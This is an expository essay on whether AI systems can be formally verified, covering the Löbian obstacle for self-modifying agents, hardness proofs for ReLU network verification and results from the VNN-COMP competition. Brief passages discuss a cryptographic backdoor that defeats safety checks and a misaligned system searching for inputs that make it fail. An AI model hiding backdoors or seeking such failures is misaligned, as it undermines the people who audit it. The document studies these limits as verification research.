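1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, because that is what L states. "L is provable" is provable too. Together these make S provable. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
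2. By assumption, the system also proves "if S is provable, then S". Combining the two gives "if L is provable, then S". But this is L, so the system has proved L.
3. Since it has proved L, it can prove that L is provable. From this and L, it proves S.

### An agent that builds its successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied Löb's theorem to AI agents that build other agents or rewrite themselves. In their setup, one agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves a certain goal. It considers building a second agent that follows the same rule. The first agent can't work out in advance everything the second will do, and if it could, it would have little reason to build the second. So it has to prove that whenever the second agent proves that an action achieves the goal, the action does achieve it.

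If an agent and its successor use the same formal system, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from trusting the successor's proofs that actions are good, except for actions the agent can already prove to be good. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can approve only one that is weaker still, so the agents lose logical strength with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

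The obstacle arises when an agent has to prove that its successor is safe, both use equally strong formal systems, and safety depends on the successor's judgement. It doesn't require high capability, so two simple theorem provers would run into it just as two superintelligent agents would. It doesn't arise if the first agent only has to prove that the successor sends all its outputs through a fixed filter, because that proof requires facts about the successor's code but no trust in its reasoning.

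Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version, in which an agent has to build a trustworthy successor more intelligent than itself. People who build AI systems face that version too, and they may not fully understand their own goals. But they don't have to prove things in the AI's formal system. A mathematician can use ordinary set theory to prove that arithmetic is consistent, which can't be proved within arithmetic itself, but then has to trust set theory.

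### Ways round the obstacle

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an agent should believe its logic is sound without proving it. The agent could then accept any proof in that logic, including proofs by a subordinate with more computing power. One reader replied that the old logic and the new belief together form a stronger system, which can't prove its own soundness. The agent can therefore trust successors that use only the old logic, but not successors that also believe the logic is sound. The objection is correct, and it limits the proposal to one step of delegation, because a successor without the belief has no grounds for trusting a successor of its own.

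Another approach changes the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the Löb conditions. These logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that its beliefs are consistent. This combination leads to a contradiction once agents can form sentences about themselves. The paper presents two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction. Any such replacement must give up or restrict some step of Löb's derivation. For example, an agent might prove something without being able to prove that it has done so.

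An agent can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose the action they estimate to have the highest expected value. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it knows only the rule it will use to decide later and not the decisions.

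The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results mathematical sketches. The theorem also concerns stability rather than safety, since an agent with a harmful goal would have no more reason to modify itself than one with a good goal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

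Giving up proof may be a smaller loss than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its surroundings are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on arbitrary assumptions about how likely different surroundings are. This is a good objection to proofs that an action will achieve a goal in the world, but a weaker one to proofs about the agent's own code, such as a proof that a filter stays in place.

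Engineers can also limit what the successor may do. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean being allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its code. The machine then gives up some of the improvements it could make without that limit.

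*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language in which programs can change the interpreter, the software that runs them, only if each change comes with a proof that whatever worked before still gives the same result. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof. In this language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2 and gives 3. One permitted change turns a number in first place into an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

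A language model could propose both the changes and the proofs without anyone having to trust the model. The system never has to prove its own reasoning sound, because a small checker examines each change separately. Programs can change the rules for accepting changes, but only if a checker one level up approves. People still have to trust the proof checker. Requiring old results to stay the same also blocks any change that would correct an old mistake.

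No rule for accepting changes can avoid every such loss. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates that accept or reject an AI system's proposed updates to itself. They prove that no gate that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs an update that contains the gate and is "good if rejected and bad if accepted". They acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but they also prove that such a gate fails in some cases at an easier task, where it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and may read the code that generates the list. Letting the gate toss coins and err up to a third of the time doesn't help, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of tosses and take the majority answer.

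A gate that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement can still be sound, but the system makes less progress. A gate could instead run each candidate from a short list for a fixed time and score the results. It would then find an improvement by that score whenever the list contains one. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the score rises at every step while the system's true performance falls. Something similar could happen if each version did better than the last during an hour-long test and worse afterwards.

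## Is verifying a network of fixed size too hard to compute?

The halting problem doesn't arise for a neural network of fixed size, and for many such networks, algorithms can decide exactly whether a forbidden output is possible. But in the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the network, and there are strong reasons to think no algorithm can avoid this. Some authors have concluded that nobody can certify a highly capable system.

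### NP-completeness

Computer scientists use the letter P for the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula like this one true:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

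Setting B and C to true works, and this is quick to check. Finding values that work may be much harder, since n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations of true and false.

3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and a fast program can translate any other problem in NP into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore solve all of NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. According to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), the question was still open in late November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic had just released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for algebraic formulas.

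### Turning a formula into a network

Many neural networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each node adds up weighted inputs and a constant, then applies max(0, x) to the sum. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to build such a network from any 3-SAT formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

1. "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
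2. "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)). This is 0 if all three are 0, and exactly 1 if one or more of them is 1.
3. For "and", the network adds up the results of all the bracketed clauses. With n clauses, the total is n only if every clause is true.

Suppose the specification forbids the output n. The network can produce this output exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. An algorithm that quickly decided whether a forbidden output is possible for every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

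The original proof had a gap, because a network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added nodes to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that these nodes also accept every value in between. If every input is ½, each "or" receives a sum of 1½ and outputs 1, so every formula appears satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by requiring each input x to satisfy max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

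Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed a forbidden input as the evidence, without showing that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits. The repaired proof instead uses a list of which ReLUs are on (passing their value through) and which are off (returning 0). Given that list, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and linear programming, a standard method for such systems, can find a matching input or rule one out in polynomial time. This works for linear specifications, which consist of inequalities such as "output 1 is at most output 2", even if the inputs have no limits.

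Verification is the opposite problem, deciding whether all outputs are acceptable, so it is co-NP-complete. One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe. But if NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers believe, then in any proof system some safe networks have no safety proof of polynomial length.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard when all the weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. Such networks can be far too small to be capable of much.

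### Linear regions

Each pattern of ReLUs that are on and off corresponds to a region of inputs in which the network computes a single linear function. The number of these regions can grow very quickly with depth. For an input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs can compute

2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the result into an identical layer gives a zigzag with two peaks, and a third layer gives four. Ten such layers contain 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 straight pieces, whereas 20 ReLUs side by side in one layer produce at most 21.

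*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes a more general result by Montúfar and colleagues from 2014. For L layers of width n and an input of d numbers, the count can grow at least as fast as (n/L)^(L(d−1)) as the layers get wider. The exponent includes the depth but not the width. For a single input number the exponent is zero, so this lower bound is constant, even though the zigzag doubles with every layer.

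Agarwal also assumes that the computation needed for exact verification grows at least in proportion to the number of regions. The zigzag is a counterexample. Each of its layers maps numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers between 0 and 1, so we can prove that the final output stays in that range, however many layers there are, without checking the regions one by one.

### Networks built to be checked

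If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can verify every ReLU network in polynomial time. But some networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex still proved several properties, including that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. It could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, making the problem far smaller.

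A network that encodes a difficult formula is hard to verify because someone built the formula into it. Training isn't designed to do this, but no theorem guarantees that trained networks are easier to verify. Designers can make a proof more feasible by limiting the number of ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange's method takes polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit. A small safety component with 20 ReLUs has about a million patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, all of which a computer can check.

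A designer can also add a final layer that computes max(0, y) − max(0, y − 1), where y is the original network's output. The result always lies between 0 and 1. The proof concerns only these two ReLUs, so it is equally short for a network of any size. This is enough to guarantee a fixed limit on an output, such as a maximum speed. It doesn't help with a requirement such as "turn right if the other aircraft approaches from the left", because that depends on how the rest of the network responds to its input.

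### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier for AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable, although a verifier can have any two of these properties. Reluplex is sound and complete but can take exponential time. Bound propagation, which computes ranges that contain every value each layer can produce, is sound and fast but fails to pass some safe networks. A procedure that passes every network is complete and fast but not sound.

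For ReLU networks, the trilemma follows directly from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. Agarwal adds a separate "statistical barrier", which concerns how much evidence a verifier can gather. The example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tries no input there can't tell them apart.

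With n queries, at least one gap between the tested points is 1/(n + 1) or wider. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds lies in the middle of this gap. A sound verifier must then reject every classifier with a threshold in the gap, including those in the aligned half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

But in the example, the verifier knows that the boundary is 0.05. It can query x = 0.05, and the classifier outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise. This one query gives the right verdict for every threshold except 0.05. In the proof, Agarwal chooses the boundary after the verifier has chosen its queries, but a real verifier normally has the specification from the start.

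A more serious problem is that Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system, including its parameters, but assumes in the proof that it learns only from queries. A white-box verifier, which reads the code or weights, can compare θ with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and very fast. Two systems may give the same output on every tested input and still have different weights, so a white-box verifier doesn't have to give them the same verdict.

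Agarwal's own experiment shows what reading the weights makes possible. A network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs was required to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A single bound computation certified this for a box that covered 49 percent of this square of inputs and contained infinitely many of them. For boxes covering 64 percent or more, the method was inconclusive, and for the whole square it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

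This failure has more ordinary explanations than the statistical barrier that Agarwal says it confirms. Simple interval bounds ignore how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, for example, they place x − x between −0.5 and 0.5, although it is always 0. The network was also only 95 percent accurate on a grid of test points, so it may violate the requirement somewhere. A complete verifier could quickly determine whether it does, because 32 ReLUs in one layer divide a plane into at most 529 regions, and linear programming can check each of them.

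Agarwal further claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, but this is wrong for white-box verifiers. Sälzer and Lange's result covers networks with infinitely many possible inputs, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could read the weights and decide whether any input leads to a forbidden output. For ReLU networks and linear specifications, verification would then be sound, complete and tractable. Nobody knows whether P = NP would also make it easy to verify specifications about the share of bad inputs, since these involve counting.

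The argument does apply to an outside auditor who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. No practical number of tests can prove that the system behaves well on every input unless the auditor knows something else about it, such as how quickly its output can change as the input changes. Access to the weights therefore determines what kind of guarantee an auditor can hope to give.

### *The Alignment Trap*

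*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) connects verification to capability more directly. Yao assumes that more capable systems can do more damage, that society tolerates less risk as the damage grows, and that the acceptable error rate ε therefore falls towards zero. Yao then gives five arguments that such low error rates cannot be achieved.

The best-supported argument concerns computation. Yao constructs a system from a formula with m variables. The system acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others, so it is perfectly safe only if all 2ᵐ inputs make the formula true. Deciding this is co-NP-complete. Even one unsafe input makes the error rate at least 2⁻ᵐ, so any tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ allows no errors, and the proof covers it too.

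Yao writes that high-stakes uses need an error rate of at most 10⁻⁹, and that this is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the intractable range in the proof shrinks as formulas get larger, because its upper limit is 2⁻ᵐ for a formula with m variables. At m = 30, that limit is below 10⁻⁹. At that tolerance, the proof covers only formulas with up to 29 variables, and a computer can try all of their combinations, at most 537 million.

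With a fixed tolerance, testers can also use random samples. If a system fails on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it passes k independent tests is less than (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a tolerance of 1 percent, 459 tests without a failure therefore give 99 percent confidence. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ requires about 4.6 billion tests. Neither number depends on the size of the system. Deciding whether an error rate lies just above or just below the limit can still be very hard, but that precision is unnecessary when the error rate is well below the limit.

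This kind of guarantee requires test inputs that resemble those in actual use. It also offers little protection against someone who searches for the rare inputs that cause failures. Yao points out that a capable system pursuing the wrong goal may search for these inputs itself. Developers then need a worst-case guarantee, which a sound but incomplete verifier can sometimes provide.

Yao argues geometrically that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would produce one with probability zero. The proof defines a safety margin for each network, based on the distance between its inputs and its decision boundary, and a network counts as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao argues that a tiny change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. That may be true if the margin is exactly ε. But Yao also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the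 weights, so a network with a margin of 2ε stays safe under every sufficiently small change.

A single node gives a counterexample. Suppose it computes max(0, wx + b) for x between 0 and 1, and an output is unsafe if it is greater than 1. Every w between 0 and 0.5 is safe with every b between 0 and 0.4, because the output never exceeds 0.9. These pairs fill a rectangle with positive area. The safe pairs do have measure zero if the specification requires an exact value. For example, the output is 0.5 for every x only if w = 0 and b = 0.5. Allowing an error of 0.01 turns this point into a small region, which training can reach.

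Yao's argument that the result extends to every positive tolerance has a set inclusion backwards. It treats the systems that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. The looser tolerance admits more systems, so the smaller set can have measure zero while the larger one does not. This is consistent with Yao's own simulation, in which 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below 1 percent. Rarity among random systems also doesn't imply that training can't find safe ones, since random networks are also bad at recognising images. A further theorem, that training paths almost never reach the safe set, assumes as an axiom that the set is thin.

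Yao gives only a proof sketch for the claim that capability and safety pull training in opposite directions. The argument is that capability rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions, so a step that improves one tends to harm the other. A score's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves it fastest. Whether the capability and safety gradients oppose each other depends on the two scores and on the current weights. For example, suppose a system has one weight w, with a capability score of −(w − 1)² and a safety score of −(w − 2)². Below w = 1, increasing w improves both scores. Between 1 and 2, it improves safety and reduces capability. The gradients do point in opposite directions at the best compromise between any two conflicting goals, but that doesn't mean the system is unsafe there.

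Yao also argues that a system that learns only from experience needs about a million samples to encounter a one-in-a-million disaster. This is correct, but engineers can also write down a requirement in advance, as Katz and colleagues did for aircraft on a collision course. Yao's final argument is that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can hold, but Yao gives no figure for the information in the rules or the capacity of a network.

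Yao also argues that a cryptographic backdoor can make any safety check infeasible. But the backdoor in this construction causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would all miss it only about one time in a thousand. A backdoor triggered by a single secret input would be a much stronger example, because testers would have almost no chance of finding it.

### Universal approximators

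A universal approximator is a type of network that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough. Yao (2025) claims in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that every useful network of this type must be full of catastrophic failures. For ReLU networks, Yao counts the boundaries between linear regions as catastrophes. Since larger networks can have more boundaries, Yao derives a maximum safe complexity, measured in neurons or parameters. For an input of two numbers, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.000028, so even one neuron would be too many.

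The formula gives such an absurd limit because a boundary between regions isn't a failure. The output of max(0, x) changes slope at 0 but doesn't jump, and moving x by 0.001 never changes the output by more than 0.001. The zigzag network has a thousand boundaries, yet its output never leaves the permitted range. Some networks of a given type can approximate dangerous functions, but a verifier has to check only the network that training produced. Yao acknowledges that networks are very useful in practice but replies that the failures are often latent. Researchers do find inputs on which tiny changes cause serious errors in the networks they test, but this doesn't prove that every useful network has such inputs.

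### Hard networks and capable networks

The NP-completeness result is the strongest one here. If P ≠ NP, it rules out a polynomial-time verifier that is right about every ReLU network. Agarwal's argument about queries is also sound, but it applies to auditors who can't see the weights. Neither result assumes anything about capability, and verification is already hard for networks with one hidden layer. To establish a tradeoff, someone would have to show that networks become harder to verify as they get better at their tasks, even when developers choose designs that make proofs easier.

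## How large a network can today's tools verify?

Trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks that encode hard formulas. Researchers test this by building verifiers and running them on networks trained for real tasks. In 2026, the networks in their main competition ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. For the larger networks, though, a proof usually covers only small changes to one particular input.

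### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose a verifier has to prove that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is never greater than 1 when x is between −1 and 1. This is true because y is the absolute value of x. The simplest kind of bound propagation computes an interval for each value in turn. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds y between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

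Splitting the problem at x = 0 proves that y is at most 1 for every input. If x is at least 0, ReLU(−x) is 0, so y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, ReLU(x) is 0, so y equals −x, which is also at most 1.

The error of interval bounds can grow quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter bounds with intervals at some points inside networks with 256 nodes per layer. The final bounds barely changed for a network labelled as two layers deep, but moved by up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six.

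### Linear bounds and branching

A tighter method, linear relaxation, proves y ≤ 1 without any splitting. It places each ReLU between two straight lines. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, which leaves y ≤ 1. For deeper networks, a method called CROWN works backwards from the output, layer by layer, until it has bounds that are linear functions of the original input.

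The choice of λ can decide whether a proof succeeds. One layer of the zigzag network, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 or 1 for the second ReLU gives an upper bound of 2, while setting it to ½ gives exactly 1. An extension called α-CROWN searches for a good λ for each ReLU with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

Sometimes no choice of slope gives a tight enough bound to prove the property. The value z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is 0 for every x, but the best linear bound shows only that z ≤ ½. To prove that z ≤ 0.1, the verifier has to split at x = 0, which gives a bound of exactly 0 on each half. Branch and bound alternates between computing bounds and splitting the cases that remain open until it proves the property or finds a counterexample.

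The number of cases can grow exponentially. Suppose a network adds up n copies of z, each with its own input. Every copy that the verifier hasn't split adds ½ to the upper bound, so to prove that the total is at most 0.1, it has to split all of them, which produces 2ⁿ cases. A person could check these copies one at a time because they don't interact, but the nodes of a trained network usually share their inputs, so they can't be checked separately.

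The verifier α,β-CROWN has won the competition every year since 2021. Much of its speed comes from writing the condition that defines each case into the bound, instead of solving a slow, separate linear program for each case. In the case x ≥ 0, for example, adding βx to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, because βx is never negative. The tool then searches for the best α and β together. Every case now requires the same matrix multiplications with different numbers, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on up to hundreds of thousands of cases at once. If a finished case shows that some combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible, the tool also adds a constraint that excludes that combination from other cases.

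GPU memory limits how large a network today's tools can verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 nodes take up about 4 gigabytes. Computing bounds for a network with that layer took 27 gigabytes, and splitting the work between two GPUs halved the memory each one needed. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

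### Aircraft collision avoidance

The first well-known success came in 2017, when Katz and colleagues verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has about 13,000 parameters in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for different pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

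Ten properties each specify a range of flight situations and restrict the network's outputs there. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. A proof covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the range, so it describes how the system behaves in flight, not only near a recorded example. It doesn't cover what happens after the aircraft follows the advice.

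Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some tasks never finished. Today's competition allows 116 seconds for each.

### The annual competition

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for correctly proving the property or refuting it with a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it reaches no answer. The organisers run the tools on rented computers of equal cost. They group related tasks into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and an extended track contains the rest.

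*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN scored 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox followed. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 tasks, giving a proof in 58 percent of them and a counterexample in 42 percent.

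*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 59 percent of the 3,373 regular tasks and refuted it in 35 percent. It left the rest unsolved, except for one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 tasks solved to the winner's 3,164. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

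The networks vary widely in size and in what the tools have to prove about them:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone stays stable within a given region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable in given flight situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to an image don't change its label |
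| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set amount |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to an image don't change its label |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a given number |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one, several or all pixels don't change the label |

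A success rate of 94 percent is weak evidence about networks in general, because people choose the tasks with the tools in mind. Almost a third of the regular tasks in 2026 came from a single benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team left out images for which an attack had found a counterexample and images that a basic method could easily verify. Benchmarks also moved between tracks from 2025 to 2026, so the increase in solved tasks isn't a reliable measure of progress.

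A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives a better idea of what branching adds. It looks for counterexamples by changing the input step by step in whatever direction brings the output closer to a violation. If that fails, it tries once to prove the property using linear bounds, without branching. It refuted 1,007 tasks to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 to the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the difference was in proofs, which have to cover every input.

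### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce different outputs. A property that holds in exact arithmetic may therefore fail when the network runs on a chip.

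Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, so they scored the 2025 results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance reversed the ranking of NNV and nnenum. It also allows counterexamples to true properties. In the example at the start, y ≤ 1 is true, and y reaches exactly 1 when x is 1. If a counterexample only has to come within a millionth of violating the property, x = 1 qualifies, so one tool could correctly prove the property while another is credited with refuting it.

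Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this is a compromise, since their reference computation also rounds.

Rounding can affect the verifier as well as the network. A verifier can protect its own bounds by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this respect when it runs on an ordinary processor. Accounting for the network's rounding requires a safety margin. To guarantee that y is at most 1, for example, engineers could prove that it is at most 0.999 without rounding and that rounding never changes it by more than 0.001. Large language models often store numbers with 16 bits or fewer, so they need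 larger margins.

Bugs in the tools are a more basic threat. In 2026, the organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from Agate, whose developer had introduced a bug at the last minute, and 94 from NeuralSAT. Even when they work as intended, some methods don't prove their answers. SobolBox can report that a property holds after sampling inputs and searching for the worst ones, and NNV sometimes uses a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that separate software can check, so that users would have to trust the checker but not the much larger verifier.

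### Transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than networks made only of ReLUs and weighted sums. In a transformer's attention layers, each token gets a score for every token it can draw information from. To compute a score, the network multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, and intervals again don't capture how these numbers are related. A verifier can split a ReLU into two exactly linear cases, but a product remains curved however finely the verifier splits it. The network then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which involves exponentials and division.

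For this reason, the competition's vision transformers are tiny. The team that built them cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with one that is easier to verify. The networks correctly classify about 60 percent of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The property to verify is that a network's classification of an image stays the same when each colour value changes by up to one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

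In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied much larger transformers, including GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. They asked whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when every number in the input's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) changes by up to 0.002. Their method certified that the token stays ahead of the 19 closest alternatives for 45 of 50 examples, and ahead of all the others in the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens for 20 examples.

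These results aren't strict proofs. Zhang and colleagues approximate the network by a linear function, estimate the approximation error from samples, and double that estimate as a safety margin, but a sample can miss the largest error. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out.

The permitted changes are also very small. By the paper's calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the certified region contains no text except the original. Anyone can find the next token for that text by running the model. The result advances verification methods, but it doesn't cover any other prompt a user might type.

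Zhang and colleagues don't need the sampled estimate for GPT-2's first layer. In 70 percent of cases, they proved that an attention head, one of the units that compute attention weights, keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the embeddings change by up to 0.001. Their attacks failed to change the token in 73 percent of cases, so the method could have certified at most 73 percent. In the second layer, where the method again relies on sampling, it certified 48 percent of cases, and attacks failed in 78 percent.

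Verification time rises quickly with model size. Certifying attention in the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, took about 45 minutes per example, compared with 22 seconds for the smaller model, even though the permitted changes were half as large. The method certified 41 percent of cases, while attacks failed in 91 percent. The inputs were about eight tokens long.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds for parts of still larger models, including Gemma 2 2B, which has more than two billion parameters. Researchers often study a component of a language model through a simpler stand-in network, and Ladner and Althoff bound how far the stand-in's output can differ from the component's. Each proof covers one layer. A verifier can handle this because it has to analyze only the two small networks and a set of possible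 inputs to the layer.

But Ladner and Althoff built that set from sampled inputs instead of deriving it from the preceding layers, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". A proof for the whole model would have to show that every possible output of one block of layers lies within the set verified for the next block. In their example from the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified set was about five times too small for this. They suggest tighter bounds, larger sets, and retraining the blocks whose outputs vary too much.

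Leading developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 and 13 million times as many as the largest of the competition's vision transformers. Long texts widen the gap further, because frontier models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens and each additional token adds inputs that the verifier must bound.

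### Size, architecture or specification?

Parameter counts explain only part of this gap. The competition's 67-million-parameter lattice networks have just two inputs, so a verifier can divide the whole input range into small squares. Most of their weights are also zero. A verifier doesn't need to consider separate cases for ReLUs that are always on or always off for the permitted inputs, so a large network with few undecided ReLUs can be easier to verify than a small one with many.

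The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that more of their ReLUs are undecided, without changing what the networks compute. The rewritten networks perform just as well but are harder to verify. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from how a network computes its function, and developers may be able to reduce that part without making the network less capable.

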